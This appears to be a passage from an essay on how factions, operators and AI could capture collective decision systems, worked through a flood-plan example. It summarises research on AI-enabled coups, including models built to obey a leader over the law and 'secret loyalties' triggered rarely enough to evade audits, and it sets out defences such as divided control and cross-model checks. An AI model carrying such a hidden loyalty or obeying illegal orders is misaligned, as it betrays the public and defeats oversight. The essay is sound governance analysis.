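The flood plans meet this condition when district 1 sets the agenda. A majority that includes district 1 prefers C to A, and another prefers A to B. Suppose B is the default and there are two rounds. District 1 proposes A. If the others reject it, B remains the default, district 1 proposes A again in the last round, and A wins. If they accept it, district 1 proposes C in the last round, and C wins. The first vote therefore decides whether C or A is the final plan. District 3 likes A least, but it votes for A in the first round because rejecting A then would make it the final plan.

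The setter's power depends on the deadline. It is much weaker in other models that Ali and colleagues cite, in which a group can always reconsider. They also cite findings that US congressional committee chairs have disproportionate influence over policy and that interest groups give more money to legislators with control over procedure.

AI would remove some of the practical limits on an agenda setter. The setter can learn what everyone prefers from agents that predict residents' views, and can use a language model to draft ten thousand proposals as easily as ten. If personal agents vote for their owners, they may also act on differences between proposals that are too small for a person to notice. A group that lets software draft its options should therefore let ordinary members add their own and be able to reopen a decision.

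### The people who run the system

Whoever operates the system may be able to change the outcome without influencing any votes. If the system adds up welfare, plan A beats plan B by 19 to 18, but raising district 3's weight by just over a fifth puts B ahead. The operator could describe this change as a correction for the district's poor survey response, and that description might be accurate.

Summaries give an operator similar power. Residents who can't read thousands of messages have to rely on the software's summaries, and an operator who softens one side's objections can change opinions without inventing anything. Operators may also see private information first. If a company learns from residents' agents which owners would sell their fields cheaply, it can buy those fields before the assembly announces where the reservoir will go.

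Giving each resident a personal agent is less of a safeguard if most of the agents come from the same company, because one update to the underlying model can then shift thousands of votes together. Under the earlier assumptions, the company would have to influence only 200 of the 10,000 residents to win nearly every close vote.

The same problem arises for whole countries. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize a state, because AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation past coups needed. The paper describes three routes to a coup, and each has a smaller version in a decision system.

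One way a faction could take control is through open loyalty, where a leader deploys AI systems built to obey that leader instead of the law. These systems would carry out illegal orders that human officials might refuse, removing an obstacle that slows coups. In the flood system, the sluice controls would follow the mayor's instructions even if the assembly had decided otherwise.

A faction could also take control through a model's secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of later work by Kwon and others, says a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. The agenda classifies these loyalties by how often they operate and how much the model decides for itself. At one extreme, a model takes a fixed action when it meets a specific trigger, which an audit could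 easily miss. At the other, it constantly judges whether and how it could help the actor. This would give auditors more behaviour to examine, but the loyalty could be hidden inside ordinary judgements. The agenda recommends building test models with known loyalties and measuring how well existing defences detect them.

The third route is exclusive access to the most capable systems. In 2026 Anthropic let selected partners use its Mythos model to strengthen their defences before it released such capabilities more widely. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* describes this as a useful precedent and says the company was by all accounts behaving responsibly. Its concern is that one private firm was deciding, by its own criteria, who could have a strategically important capability. In the districts, a landowner whose agent was much better than everyone else's could find a loophole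 in the compensation rules that no other member's agent could detect.

*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a more gradual capture. In its fictional scenario, a company supplies an official council's AI advisers, security and data analysis. The company's systems come to draft most proposals, evaluate the options and control what other members see. The executives could seize power openly but have no need to, because thousands of small recommendations already favour them. Something similar would happen to a collective decision system with a dishonest operator, and it would not require a dramatic leap in AI ability.

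The coup scenarios do need such a leap, which is their most doubtful part. 80,000 Hours accepts that AI may not become powerful enough, that several developers may stay roughly level, and that people with power today will fight to keep it. Coups in mature democracies are also extremely rare. Plotters might hold back because they couldn't be sure their AI would obey them. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that plotters would have to trust their AI systems and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems in check, so they might enable the systems to take power themselves.

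One argument for concentrating power is that it would reduce other dangers. A single developer with no rivals would feel less pressure to neglect safety, and fewer people could misuse dangerous technology. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation and cooperation might also reduce those dangers, and that the struggle to become the only power could increase them. It does not conclude whether concentration would reduce danger overall. The argument for a single owner is even weaker for a flood system, because giving one company control of the sluices would not prevent a war.

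### When the whole group is the faction

A system can serve every member of a group faithfully and still do great harm to people outside it. The district downstream has no seat in the assembly, so the assembly's total leaves out its welfare. That district would get 2 units under plan A and 8 under plan C. Building firms could also use an excellent collective system to agree on higher prices, so that every firm gains because its customers pay more.

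Williams's distinction between good and bad hive minds doesn't address this, because he defines a good one by what it does for its own members, and membership can change. If districts 1 and 2 expel district 3, plan A gives the two remaining members 9 units each, more in total than either alternative would give them. The system can then choose plan A and be optimising for all its members, even though district 3 gets only 1 unit.

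James Madison's *Federalist No. 10*, written in 1787 in support of the proposed US constitution, counted a majority as a faction if it acted against other citizens' rights or the community's lasting interests. Madison hoped that a large republic would contain so many interests that none could easily form a majority. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part II* considers this argument alongside McKelvey's theorem. McKelvey's result suggests a drawback, since an agenda setter can exploit shifting majorities on many issues.

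A more intelligent assembly can do more harm to outsiders. It could find the plan that sends as much water to the downstream district as the law allows, and predict which outsiders would be too poor or too disorganised to sue. A less capable assembly might leave the district alone because it can't work out how to shift the water there safely.

Giving outsiders votes helps when somebody can identify them in time, but if everyone affected has a veto, almost any plan will fail. Compensation is often better, because a group that has to pay for the damage it causes will take that damage into account. If a flood wall brings the members £30 million and costs people downstream £50 million, members who are fully liable would lose £20 million by building it. But somebody outside the group has to measure the damage and enforce the payment, and future people and animals can't bring a claim.

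### What the defences cost

The most obvious answer to fake members is proof of personhood, which would let a system admit each person only once and so prevent anyone from running 200 accounts. Schroeder and colleagues think stronger evidence of identity is among the most promising ways to make manipulation harder, but warn that it would not fully solve the problem. Millions of people online lack identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may also need to speak anonymously. The system could verify people, let them post anonymously, and ask them to verify again from time to time.

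Even a perfect check can't stop real people from selling their votes. If verified residents will follow instructions for £50 each, a bloc of 200 costs £10,000, which is very little compared with the value of a flood wall contract. A secret ballot helps because the buyer can't confirm how anyone voted. Personal agents could undo that protection if residents can show a buyer their agents' instructions.

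Random selection stops a faction from choosing who takes part. If 1% of residents belong to a faction, a random panel of 200 will contain about two of them. But people can decline. If 5% of ordinary residents accept the invitation and every member of the faction does, the faction makes up about 17% of those willing to serve. Organisers can pay people to attend and balance the panel by age or district, but they can't balance it by an allegiance that people hide. A small panel may also leave out the one resident who knows a relevant fact, and 200 known people are easier to bribe or lobby than 10,000.

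Published rules would let members see a changed weight or an odd order of votes. Outside auditors could check that the software follows the rules. Audits cost money, and publishing the rules can help a faction evade them, since it can study a published method for detecting fake accounts and learn what to avoid. Schroeder and colleagues want constant monitoring for suspicious coordination, with public audits, so that nobody has to rule on which opinions are true. But genuine campaigns also produce sudden bursts of similar messages. A poorly designed detector could silence 200 farmers who are angry about the same wall, and a faction could deliberately misreport them as bots.

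Auditors can also miss a secret loyalty by testing the wrong situations. If it operates in one situation out of 10,000, then 1,000 random tests have less than a 10% chance of triggering it. Whoever appoints the auditor may also want a friendly one. The 2025 paper on swarms warns that platforms profit from fake accounts that inflate their figures, and so may not look hard for them. It also warns that governments could use audit requirements to punish platforms they dislike. Government oversight may therefore make it easier for officials to take control, even if it makes capture by a company harder.

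Dividing control means no single body does all of the work of drafting the options, running the software, counting the votes and carrying out the decision. Suppose a faction has an independent 10% chance of capturing each of three bodies. If one body decides alone, the faction controls the decision 10% of the time. If all three must agree, it controls the decision only 0.1% of the time. But about 27% of the time it holds at least one body and can block any decision. If any two of the three can decide, the faction has control 2.8% of the time, and a single captured body can't block the other two. This looks like a good compromise for most decisions.

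The calculation no longer holds if all three bodies use the same AI model, because a faction that corrupts the model gains control of all three at once. Dividing authority also slows decisions. In a flood, two bodies may not be able to meet before the water arrives. If one body can act alone in an emergency, that power becomes the most valuable target for a faction.

The districts could help detect a corrupted model by giving the same question to systems from two companies and investigating when the answers differ. Agreement is weak evidence that both answers are correct, since language models share many mistakes. It is better evidence against a secret loyalty, because two rival companies are unlikely to have hidden the same one unless one built its model from the other's. Running two systems also costs more, and competing systems may attract members by shifting burdens onto outsiders.

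The right to leave gives an operator a reason to behave well, but only if members notice that something is wrong. Schroeder and colleagues make this point about social media, where users can't "vote with their feet" because they can't tell good fakes from real people. The right to leave also works better for a buying club than for flood control, because a district can't move away from its river.

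These defences work best together because they fail in different ways. A group that requires proof of personhood can still have a dishonest agenda setter, and a faction can still buy votes even if the agenda is honest.

If the districts could afford only two of these safeguards, published rules and divided control would probably be the best choice, because both offer some protection even against an insider.

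### Should a group decentralise every decision?

Williams would do more than divide control. He argues that individuals decide some steps in making and using every technology, and can turn any of those steps to their own benefit. He thinks private interests will keep directing the result unless the group can take over all of those decisions. The agenda example supports him, since an assembly can vote on everything except the order of the votes and still lose control.

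Residents have limited attention. Suppose the districts let them vote on a thousand small decisions a week, and only 100 residents vote on each. If each of those 100 is equally likely to vote either way, a bloc of about ten more people voting together wins more than 80% of the time. A faction that could never win a referendum could win hundreds of obscure votes on matters such as pump contracts. Personal AI agents could vote on every decision for residents, but the companies that supply the agents would then become a new centre of power.

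Somebody also has to write the platform's code, keep the register of members and repair the servers. A system that is called decentralised still depends on these people, and the label may make them harder to find. Residents can question a named official who changes a district's weight, take her to court or vote her out, but they may have nobody to question if the change emerges from the actions of ten thousand agents.

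Central institutions are easier to hold to account, but a faction that captures one gains a great deal at once. Schroeder and colleagues note that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information, so a government can't automatically be trusted to judge what is misleading. Courts, voters and journalists can hold an institution to account only while they have the independence and information to do so.

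The case for decentralising is strongest for choices about values that many people will turn out for, such as how much priority to give the worst-off district. Routine and technical work seems safer with a few separate bodies that publish what they do and whose heads residents can dismiss. That arrangement still wouldn't protect district 3 from the other two, since the same majority that floods it could dismiss anyone who objected. District 3 and the people downstream would need a court that the majority can't easily replace.
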